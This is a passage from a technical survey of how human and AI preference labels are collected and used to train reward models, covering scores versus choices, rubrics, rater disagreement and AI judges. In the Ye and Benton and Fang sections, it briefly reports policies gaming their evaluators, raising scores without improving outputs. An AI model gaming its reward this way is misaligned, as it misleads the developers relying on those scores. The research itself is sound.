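People therefore agreed with each other to a similar degree in both formats, which counts against the common view that comparisons are easier to label reliably. But the labels changed with the format, since a person's choice matched their own scores about as often as it matched another person's choice, though self-agreement was somewhat higher when measured by kappa.

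Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things. Their experiment cannot establish this, because nobody answered the same question twice in the same format. Raters often contradict themselves on repeated items, as described in the previous section, so some of the 40% mismatch would probably appear even if the format stayed the same.

The items that divided raters also differed between formats. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. But with two raters per item, a large disagreement is partly due to chance, so one would expect a low overlap even if some items were harder in both formats. Pooling the labels from both formats did not raise overall agreement.

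The format of the final test can also affect which reward model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When the judges chose between answers directly, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the base model and the score-trained one by 5.3. When the judges scored each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The researchers conclude that each test favours the model trained on the same format. The first result fits that conclusion well, but the second difference, 0.7 points on 553 prompts, is too small to show anything by itself. A cautious developer would still run the final test in both formats.

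### Regression and Bradley–Terry on the same answers

None of this shows which format trains the better evaluator. Most datasets contain only scores or only choices, so evaluators trained on different formats usually also differ in the prompts, answers and raters behind their training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both formats for the same set of answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators from Scale AI first scored each answer on five attributes, including helpfulness, then said which answer was better and by how much, and explained why. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

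The researchers recorded strength as m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and tried two ways of using it:

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The margin loss requires a larger score gap for a stronger preference, which makes sense only if one step of preference strength corresponds to about one point of score. The scaled loss counts a "much better" label three times, so if three raters slightly preferred A and one strongly preferred B, it would give A and B equal scores.

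All the evaluators started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the researchers tested them on RewardBench in late 2024.

| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness score, squared error | 93.0 |
| All five attribute scores, squared error | 92.4 |
| Choice, Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Choice and strength, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choice and strength, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness score first, then scaled loss | 93.7 |

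RewardBench has 2,985 items, so each score has a sampling error of about half a point, and the difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is within that error. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Training on one format and then the other gave the best of the six results, and extrapolating the change in the model's weights raised it to 94.1. The gain from using both formats suggests that each holds some information the other lacks. For instance, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

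Scores and choices agreed much more closely here than in the experiments above. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90, compared with 0.55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters. Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar annotations for each pair, while Dsouza and Kovatchev compared individual labels. Wang's annotators also scored both answers just before choosing between them, so the scores probably influenced the choice. The near-tie between the two losses may therefore not hold when scores and choices are collected separately.

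The evaluators' scores also differ in how easy they are to interpret. The regression model's scores usually fall between 0 and 4, like its training labels, so a score of 3 means "mostly helpful". The best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Developers can therefore use a fixed cut-off to discard bad fine-tuning data only with the regression model's scores.

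The benefit of strength labels is less certain than the table suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained on the strength that raters stated in MultiPref ("slight" or "clear"), and gained only 0.6 points on RewardBench 2, which could easily be chance. Training on agreement among the raters gained 3.0 points and matched the standard model's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. The strength labels in HelpSteer2-Preference are averages, so a value of 3 means that several annotators independently saw a large difference. These labels may work better partly because they reflect agreement as well as strength.

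### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Raters who give scores or make choices usually judge by overall impression, whereas raters who use a rubric check the output against a list. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise choices on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief. The tasks and their rubrics, which legal experts had written, came from Harvey, a legal AI company. The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience.

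The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels of quality. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 versions for each task and level. For a given task, each lawyer either scored one document from each level against the rubric or chose the better document in each of the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

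| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling each task's judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The choices recovered the intended order much better and took less than half the time. The gap in the first row is large because pooling amplifies a modest advantage. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 choices. If each choice is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Rubric scores start much closer to chance, so pooling helps them less. Where the weaker documents score higher on average under a rubric, adding more scores only reinforces the wrong order.

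In five rubrics that the researchers examined, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness, so the rubrics did not obviously test the wrong things. But documents from different quality levels received the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. Across all comparisons between excellent and intermediate documents on a criterion, the excellent one got more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. For example, a criterion that only checks whether a memo mentions a deadline gives the same points to two memos that both mention it, even if one handles it better.

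All these results depend on the prompts having produced documents in the intended order of quality. Two checks support that order. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels in 69 and 67 of 100 pairs. However, the most experienced raters agreed with the order least often. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the higher-level document 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have read less carefully, or they may judge documents by different standards from those in the prompts.

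The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order almost perfectly. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the weaker document in 300 pairs with a version longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged the pairs again. The share of choices for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

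If length helped the excellent document in the first round exactly as much as it hurt it in the second, length accounts for (70.3 − 43.7)/2 = 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point lead over chance, or about two-thirds. Against a weaker document of equal length, the excellent one would then win 57.0% of the time. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although nobody has corrected the rubric figure for length. The remaining 7-point lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

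Length may be a legitimate part of quality here, since a longer memo can cover more exceptions, and the rewritten documents may also have differed in other ways. The experiment supports the claim that choices carry a stronger signal than these rubrics, but it doesn't show how much of that signal an evaluator should learn.

### The case for rubrics

If an evaluator prefers long answers, a record of which answer won each pair does little to help a developer correct it. A rubric lets them see which criteria gave longer answers more points, and change or remove those criteria. They can also reuse the criteria for outputs from later models. Raters may still let their overall impression of an answer affect their scores on individual criteria, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their crowd workers.

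Rubrics have also done well as rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training a policy on checklist-style rubrics in medicine and science worked much better than training on overall scores, and at least as well as training on rewards based on a reference answer. Those baselines are AI judgements, so the results give little evidence about how rubrics compare with preference-trained reward models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Viswanathan and colleagues that makes this comparison, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, which found an advantage for rubrics on instruction-following.

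These results are consistent with the legal one because the tasks differ in how easy it is to list what a good answer needs. A request for three bullet points of under 20 words each is almost a rubric already, and medical and scientific questions often have facts that an answer must include. Yang and colleagues point out that much of this research assumes a rubric generated from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. That assumption is doubtful in fields where experts dispute the reference answer.

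*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small example of rubric training on instruction-following. Its 402 prompts averaged 7.4 expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and the share of criteria met served as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30, while the average answer became 33% shorter. Longer answers evidently weren't needed to earn this reward, in contrast to the lawyers' choices. But the held-out set is small, and the same kind of rubric score served as both the reward and the measure of success.

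Developers can combine the formats. *C2* (2026) starts from ordinary pairwise preferences and trains an evaluator to use rubrics, pairing each training example with one helpful rubric and one misleading rubric. An 8-billion-parameter evaluator reached an average accuracy of 78.5%, the same as a comparison model that received rubrics from a model four times larger. With this method, experts don't have to write the criteria, though it works only to the extent that criteria can express a preference. The rubrics may also reproduce the raters' biases, but developers have a chance to notice them there.

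### Training on the explanation

A written critique holds the most information about a judgement, but training on critiques doesn't guarantee a more accurate evaluator. Wang and colleagues also trained models to write the annotators' explanations and then name the better answer. The best model trained to write full explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model with the same setup trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. Both scored lower than the models that produce a numerical score.

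Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learns the reasons for a preference better on its own than by imitating human explanations. The loss may also contribute, because cross-entropy on a paragraph rewards the model for predicting every word, including those unrelated to the verdict. The annotators wrote free-form explanations for only about 6,600 comparisons, so the researchers warn that larger or more structured data could give a different result.

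Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found a large benefit from written feedback using a different test, which measured how long an evaluator stays useful while a policy trains against it. The policy was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, trained to write 1,000-word stories. The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a detailed assessment of each story and then scored it out of 100. The researchers used these assessments and scores to train an evaluator that was also built from Qwen3-8B.

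In each round, the policy trained against the evaluator for a few hundred steps, the expert graded a fresh batch of stories, and the researchers updated the evaluator. For comparison, they also trained a policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised those scores by 39 points.

| What the evaluator learned from | Expert gradings | Result |
|---|---|---|
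| Full written grading, including the score | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | All of the 39-point gain |
| Score only | Same as above | Over-optimised within 200 steps in every round |
| Full written grading, including the score | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% of the gain |
| Written feedback without the score | Same as above | About 80% of the gain |

Each update made the scores-only evaluator agree with the expert again, but the policy soon learned new ways to raise its score without improving the stories. Leaving out the expert's score did no apparent harm as long as the evaluator had the written feedback. That would suit human experts, who may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to choose between a score of 71 and one of 74.

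However, the two evaluators differed in more than their training labels. The evaluator trained on written gradings reasons in text before it gives a score, while the scores-only evaluator produces a number directly. The scores-only evaluator's weakness could come from the missing feedback, the missing reasoning or both. Testing an evaluator that reasons in text but learns only from scores would help separate these explanations.

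The expert was Claude, so the result may not hold for human experts. A language model's assessments are long and consistent in style, and another language model can probably imitate them more easily than a busy editor's notes. The experiment also measured success by the expert's own scores, so it shows how well an evaluator copies Claude's taste in stories but doesn't test whether that taste is good. Ye and Benton ran only one or two training runs per method. They repeated the full-feedback method with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing plans for alignment research experiments, and the method again recovered the whole gain, but they tested the scores-only evaluator only on stories.

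Ye and Benton also tried condensing the feedback into a rubric. The expert model wrote grading instructions based on ten graded stories, and the small model followed them without further training. This recovered up to 35% of the gain with about 3,000 expert gradings, most of them used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round of rubric writing. The rubric may have left out too much of the feedback, or the small model may have been unable to apply it well without training.

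## When raters disagree

Careful, consistent raters can still choose different answers because they want different things. When a developer pools their labels to train an evaluator that gives each answer a single score, everyone gets the same ranking, and the training loss determines how much each person's preferences count.

### How Bradley–Terry training combines votes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the evaluator's input, such as who the rater was. The paper proves that, even with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average share of wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and an evaluator that can give any answer any score.

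The result can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, yet B has the highest Borda count. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these percentages puts B about 0.31 ahead of A. The evaluator would then predict that raters choose B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of them choose A.

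This happens because comparisons with C raise B's score more than A's. Everyone prefers B to C, but only 60% prefer A to C. Without C, the counts are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A wins. A also wins if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either of them with C. A developer can therefore change which of two answers scores higher by adding a third answer to the dataset.

Raters can also exploit this. If the 60% who like A best falsely rank C above B, B's count falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this incentive to misreport preferences.

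B may still be a reasonable choice, because no rater ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. If each rater values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, each answer's average value equals its Borda count, and B has the highest average.

Borda count gives bad results when some people care much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If a response that mentions the grant is worth 1 point less to 80% of users and 10 points more to the other 20%, it is worth 1.2 points more on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out. An evaluator trained on honest numerical ratings with squared error would learn the average and score the response that mentions the grant higher. However, ratings give more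 influence to anyone who exaggerates, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many there are. But Bradley–Terry training gets the order right if individual raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. That assumption would be reasonable if disagreement were just noise.

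### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* gives reasons to doubt that assumption. The researchers sampled pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters had picked different winners, and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories. A disagreement could have several causes.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
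| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Length matters most in both datasets. Some people want 50 words on whether to buy a gold or a silver necklace and others want 350, although earlier sections treated a preference for length as one that raters share. The pooled label records only the balance between them. Very long answers and refusals also divide people more than ordinary answers do. When the amount of disagreement varies between answers in this way, Borda count and average value can differ.

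The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preference rather than error. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the texts instead of asking the raters. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same samples, they agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). A difference in length between two answers also doesn't show whether a rater who chose the shorter one would choose it again.

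Ideally, an evaluator would give nearly equal scores to two answers that split raters evenly. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter evaluators on each dataset and found similar score gaps on split pairs and on pairs where raters agreed. They then tested whether a small gap could detect strong disagreement. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random split pair as more divisive than a random other pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry evaluators scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two large public reward models did no better on MultiPref, where Skywork scored 0.49 and Nemotron 0.40.

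Training evaluators on every vote instead of the majority verdict did not help. It made them less confident even on pairs where raters agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average probability that the evaluator gave to its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67%. With unlimited data, training on every vote would produce even odds for evenly split pairs, but with about 10,000 pairs, the evaluators apparently didn't learn which ones would divide raters.

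### Lasting differences and hidden indifference

A 50–50 vote can mean that people have opposite tastes or that nobody has a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which kinds of label can tell these cases apart. In its model, each rater has a stable tendency on a given pair but may also have no preference, in which case a forced choice is a coin toss. The paper proves that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference. For example, the following three groups of raters would produce the same votes.

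| Raters | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans one way or the other at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking the same rater twice identifies lasting differences between raters, and allowing "no preference" identifies indifference. A developer needs both to distinguish these cases from random leanings. Random leanings call for more labels, lasting differences may call for separate evaluators, and indifference means an evaluator can learn little from the pair.

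Saravanan and colleagues also derive a measure of lasting difference between raters. It is twice the gap between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater disagrees with themselves, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the earlier illustration of repeated labels, raters contradicted themselves 20% of the time and each other 27% of the time, so the measure is 0.14.

The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent after accounting for the rater's stable tendency. If raters remember their first answers and repeat them, differences between raters will look more stable than they are. A high value can also occur because raters consistently interpret the instructions differently from one another.

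The method needs many labels to judge a single pair. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels per pair and up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 judgements that allowed "no preference". MultiPref has only four labels per pair. A developer could still estimate the average lasting disagreement across a dataset by repeating a few judgements on each of many pairs.

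### Keeping the vote shares

The simplest remedy is to train on the share of raters who chose each answer, known as a soft label, instead of the majority verdict. If three out of four raters choose A, the loss becomes

loss = −[0.75 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.25 log σ(r(B) − r(A))]

The loss is smallest when A leads by log 3, or about 1.10. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so only other examples and limits on training restrict how wide the gap gets.

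Soft labels do not fix the Borda problem because they preserve the vote shares. Majority labels change the voting rule. In the three-answer example, A wins both of its majority votes, B wins one and C wins none, so an evaluator trained on majority labels would rank A first. Those labels also omit the fact that 40% of raters like A least.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with soft labels using a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref. The evaluator trained on majority labels was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9% versus 71.7%). The one trained on soft labels did better on PPE-P, a test set of human preferences (59.3% versus 57.1%), and its predicted probabilities there were closer to the actual choices. When the training data was HelpSteer3, the soft-label evaluator was slightly more accurate on both tests.

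Soft labels may matter more when a policy trains against the evaluator. Fang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy and measured its quality with a separate, larger reward model. Quality fell quickly when the policy trained against the majority-label evaluator, even though that evaluator had been about as good as the soft-label one at picking the best of several answers. This fits the idea that majority labels make an evaluator overconfident about contested features, which the policy can exploit. But the larger reward model is also a learned evaluator, so nobody has shown that people would see the same decline.

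The main cost is that every pair needs several raters. On a fixed budget, four votes per pair means a quarter as many pairs.

### Predicting a range of scores

A single score cannot represent the difference between an answer that everyone finds mediocre and one that half of raters love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed distributional preference learning, in which the evaluator predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and gives the probability that A beats B as

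P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A developer can then be cautious and rank answers by a low point in the predicted range instead of the average.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic-HH, where raters judged about half of the pairs on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness. The evaluators had no information about which standard applied to which pair. The researchers then gave the evaluators pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, requests designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher.

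| Evaluator | Labels | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
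| Score levels, ranked by lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores by itself slightly increased how often harmful answers ranked higher. The improvement came from ranking answers by the lowest 1% of that range, which penalises an answer that is good by one standard and bad by the other. In the best case, this roughly halved the rate at which harmful answers ranked higher and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. Such caution works well for harmful requests because refusing them is usually right, but for poems it would favour inoffensive ones.

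The ranges were also some evidence that the data mixed two standards. In the version with a mean and deviation, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined data.

The method did less well on ordinary disagreement between raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, the original training loss gave an AUROC of 0.549 for detecting split pairs in MultiPref and predicted individual votes with only 53.3% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for a standard Bradley–Terry evaluator. The researchers' own version raised the AUROC to 0.615 and accuracy to 66.4%. On HelpSteer2, it reached an AUROC of 0.582, also with no loss of accuracy. A version that predicted the spread of raters' five-point scores detected disagreement better, with an AUROC of 0.648, but lost about 2 points of accuracy. These results are better than guessing,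 but with an AUROC of 0.615, the evaluator still ranks the wrong pair as more divisive almost 40% of the time.

Fang and colleagues identify one reason the spread is hard to learn. Multiplying every mean and every deviation by 10 leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the scale of either. This ambiguity alone would not change any ranking, even one based on the lowest 1%. In their experiments, however, the predicted deviations closely followed the predicted means, so the deviations added little information about disagreement.

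Their solution is to add two labels to each answer, recording whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. With thresholds of −1 and 1, if 84% of judgements put an answer above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

After training on MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with these extra labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 71.7% for soft labels alone. On PPE-P it was slightly lower, 58.2% compared with 59.3%. The comparison evaluators did not receive the extra labels, so the gain on RewardBench may come from the information about answer quality in DeepSeek's labels rather than from a better account of disagreement. Human raters could supply the thresholds instead, but they would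 have to be paid to judge every answer individually as well as in pairs.

### Training several evaluators

Another option is to use several rankings instead of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set of evaluators so that, for each pair of answers, the weighted share of evaluators ranking one higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the three-answer example, one evaluator that ranks A, B, C with a weight of 0.6 and another that ranks B, C, A with a weight of 0.4 would reproduce the vote shares exactly.

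The first evaluator learns from the vote shares, and each later one learns from the errors that remain. Halpern and colleagues tried this on four datasets and compared the error with the lowest possible for any single evaluator that always picks one winner. On a 60–40 pair, that minimum is 0.4², or 0.16. Sets of two to four evaluators had lower error than this minimum on all four datasets, and the benefit levelled off at around six evaluators.

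The experiment compared the sets of evaluators with a single evaluator's choices of winner, not with its predicted probabilities. That baseline is easier to beat, because a single Bradley–Terry evaluator can also predict 60% for a 60–40 pair. A set does add several complete rankings, each of which can guide a different policy. A developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight.

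The evaluators may not correspond to real groups of people. Many different populations could produce the same votes, so an evaluator might combine one group's taste in poetry with another group's views on refusals. The method also needs several raters per pair, a training run for each evaluator, and another for each policy.

### Asking for ties

Letting raters declare a tie is easier, since it only requires adding a button. Ties reveal some of the indifference that forced choices hide, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that no number of extra forced choices can replace them. The improved method in *Diverging Preferences* uses ties and the difference between slight and strong preferences, both of which the older method discards. That may explain part of the rise in accuracy from 53.3% to 66.4%, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the benefit of ties alone is unknown.

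Ties give the evaluator less information about which answer is better, and a tired rater can use them to avoid a difficult comparison. Raters also use them inconsistently. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people often called a pair equal in one label format but not in the other. A tie may mean both answers are good, both are bad, or the rater can't compare them, so a developer who needs to know which must offer separate options.

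### Whose opinions reward models match

If pooled labels favour some people's preferences, a reward model trained on them might match some groups' opinions better than others'. Elle (*Reward Model Perspectives*, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys and on PRISM. The models scored each possible reply, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with different groups' replies. A match of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

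How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, ranging on PRISM from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model. The models differed less in which groups they matched best. On the survey questions, their rankings of groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the best matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The models agreed closely on the order of income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but hardly at all on citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

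Elle also tested prompts that told the models which group to represent, for example by including a short biography. These prompts had little effect, and most models matched the target groups better without them. A developer therefore can't count on a prompt to correct for a narrow pool of raters.

These results from finished models can't show that the choice of raters caused the pattern. Elle did not vary the raters, and the seven models differ in size, base model and training data. At least one of them, Starling, learned from AI feedback instead of human labels. The shared order could come from text that all the base models were trained on before any rater was involved.

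It could also come partly from the method of comparison. A model that gives similar scores to every reply produces nearly equal percentages, which will be closest to those of groups whose opinions are evenly divided. If several models do this, they will rank the groups in a similar order without having learned anyone's opinions. Elle ran the models in 2024, so newer models may behave differently. To isolate the effect of the raters, a researcher would need to have different groups label the same pairs, train a copy of the same base model on each group's labels, and compare the results.

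## Labels written by AI judges

Developers use AI judges mainly because human labels are expensive. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with human annotators and $0.06 with GPT-4. The relative difference can be much larger on simple tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers about $0.083 to label a short social media comment, compared with about $0.001 for GPT-5.2.

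An AI judge's label records one model's judgment under one prompt. Human labels also contain many errors, so the two sources are best compared by the kinds of errors they contain and how easily an evaluator can learn those errors.

### From a prompt to a soft label

Lee's team used PaLM 2, a family of Google language models, as the judge without training it for the task. The prompt starts with instructions to choose the better answer, which may include criteria like those a human annotator would receive. A few worked examples may follow, and the prompt ends with the user's request, the two answers and the words "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities that the model would continue with "1" or "2" and rescaled them to add up to 1.

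Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, takes its judging criteria from a written list of principles. Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic trained the reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences and didn't compare the two.

The researchers first ask the judge to explain which answer is better, then add the explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities. They also run every pair in both orders and average the results. For the two answers about the Moon, a judge might give A a 75% chance of being better when A comes first and 55% when it comes second, for an average of 65%. Training on that soft label pulls the gap between A's score and B's towards log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62.

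Averaging over both answer orders prevents position from deciding the winner, but it doesn't fully recover the preference the judge would give based on content alone. Suppose the content alone gives answer A log-odds of 0.5, and the judge adds s to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first.

| Position bias, s | A first | A second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% |
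| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% |

A still wins but by a smaller margin, much as it does with random label error. In this simple model, averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would restore the full 62%. A developer who saves money by judging each pair in only one order should at least randomise that order, because an evaluator could otherwise learn to favour whichever model's answers usually came first.

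When shown each pair of outputs in both orders, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so on 56% of pairs, nearly always picking the second. A fixed correction for position that helped one of these judges would therefore harm the other.

Other changes to the prompt helped less. On summaries, asking the judge to reason raised agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5% under short instructions and from 77.4% to 78.0% under detailed ones. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 sampled explanations also lowered it. With 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons per task, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

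Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78% with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73–77% of pairs in that dataset. This comparison favors the judge because they had kept only summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, and those are easier to get right.

### Human and AI labels for the same pairs

For each of three tasks, the researchers trained one evaluator on the original human labels and another on AI labels for the same dataset. They then trained a policy against each evaluator and asked people to judge the policies' outputs. The evaluators and policies started from the smallest PaLM 2 model, and the largest wrote the AI labels.

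| Measure | Labels | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's accuracy on held-out human labels | Human | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| | AI | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| People prefer the policy to its starting model | Human | 73% | 64% | – |
| | AI | 71% | 63% | – |
| People judge the policy's response harmless | Human | – | – | 76% |
| | AI | – | – | 88% |

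In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue, so the two were about equal on those tasks. The policy trained on AI labels was clearly better on harmlessness.

The evaluators trained on AI labels were nevertheless worse at predicting human labels on every task. As in the Moon example, an evaluator that shares the raters' habits scores better on held-out labels. A comparison of two judge prompts supports this. Labels from the short prompt produced an evaluator with 77.9% accuracy, and labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning produced one with 74.2%. Yet people preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time. A developer who selected on held-out accuracy would have kept the policy people liked less, though this is only one pair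 of policies.

Length explains part of the gains over the starting model. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowers their win rates to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels, which is still nearly a tie. The researchers also used a language model as a judge when choosing the final version of every policy, so the comparison wasn't entirely between human and AI judgment.

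The smallest PaLM 2 model produced useful labels despite its flaws. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but an evaluator trained on its labels predicted held-out human choices with 66.4% accuracy, and people preferred the resulting policy to its starting model 68% of the time. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of pairs, but an evaluator can be more accurate than its labels when many of their errors come from the order in which the summaries were shown, because the evaluator isn't given that order.

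Lee and colleagues also tried removing the learned evaluator. During training, the judge scored each new output from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. People preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length) over one trained with a learned evaluator whose labels came from a judge of the same size. The researchers suggest that a learned evaluator loses some of the judge's information and goes out of date as the policy changes. Using the judge directly avoids both problems, but the judge has to grade every output the policy produces in training.

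These were small models doing short tasks in 2023. People can also like two sets of outputs equally even if one is less accurate. In the outputs inspected, the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details in its summaries, while the policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote less fluently. But a blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference.

### A very small model as annotator

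Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested whether a much weaker model could replace most of the human labels. They trained a small annotator model on 30% of the human labels in Anthropic-HH and had it label the rest. They then trained larger policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

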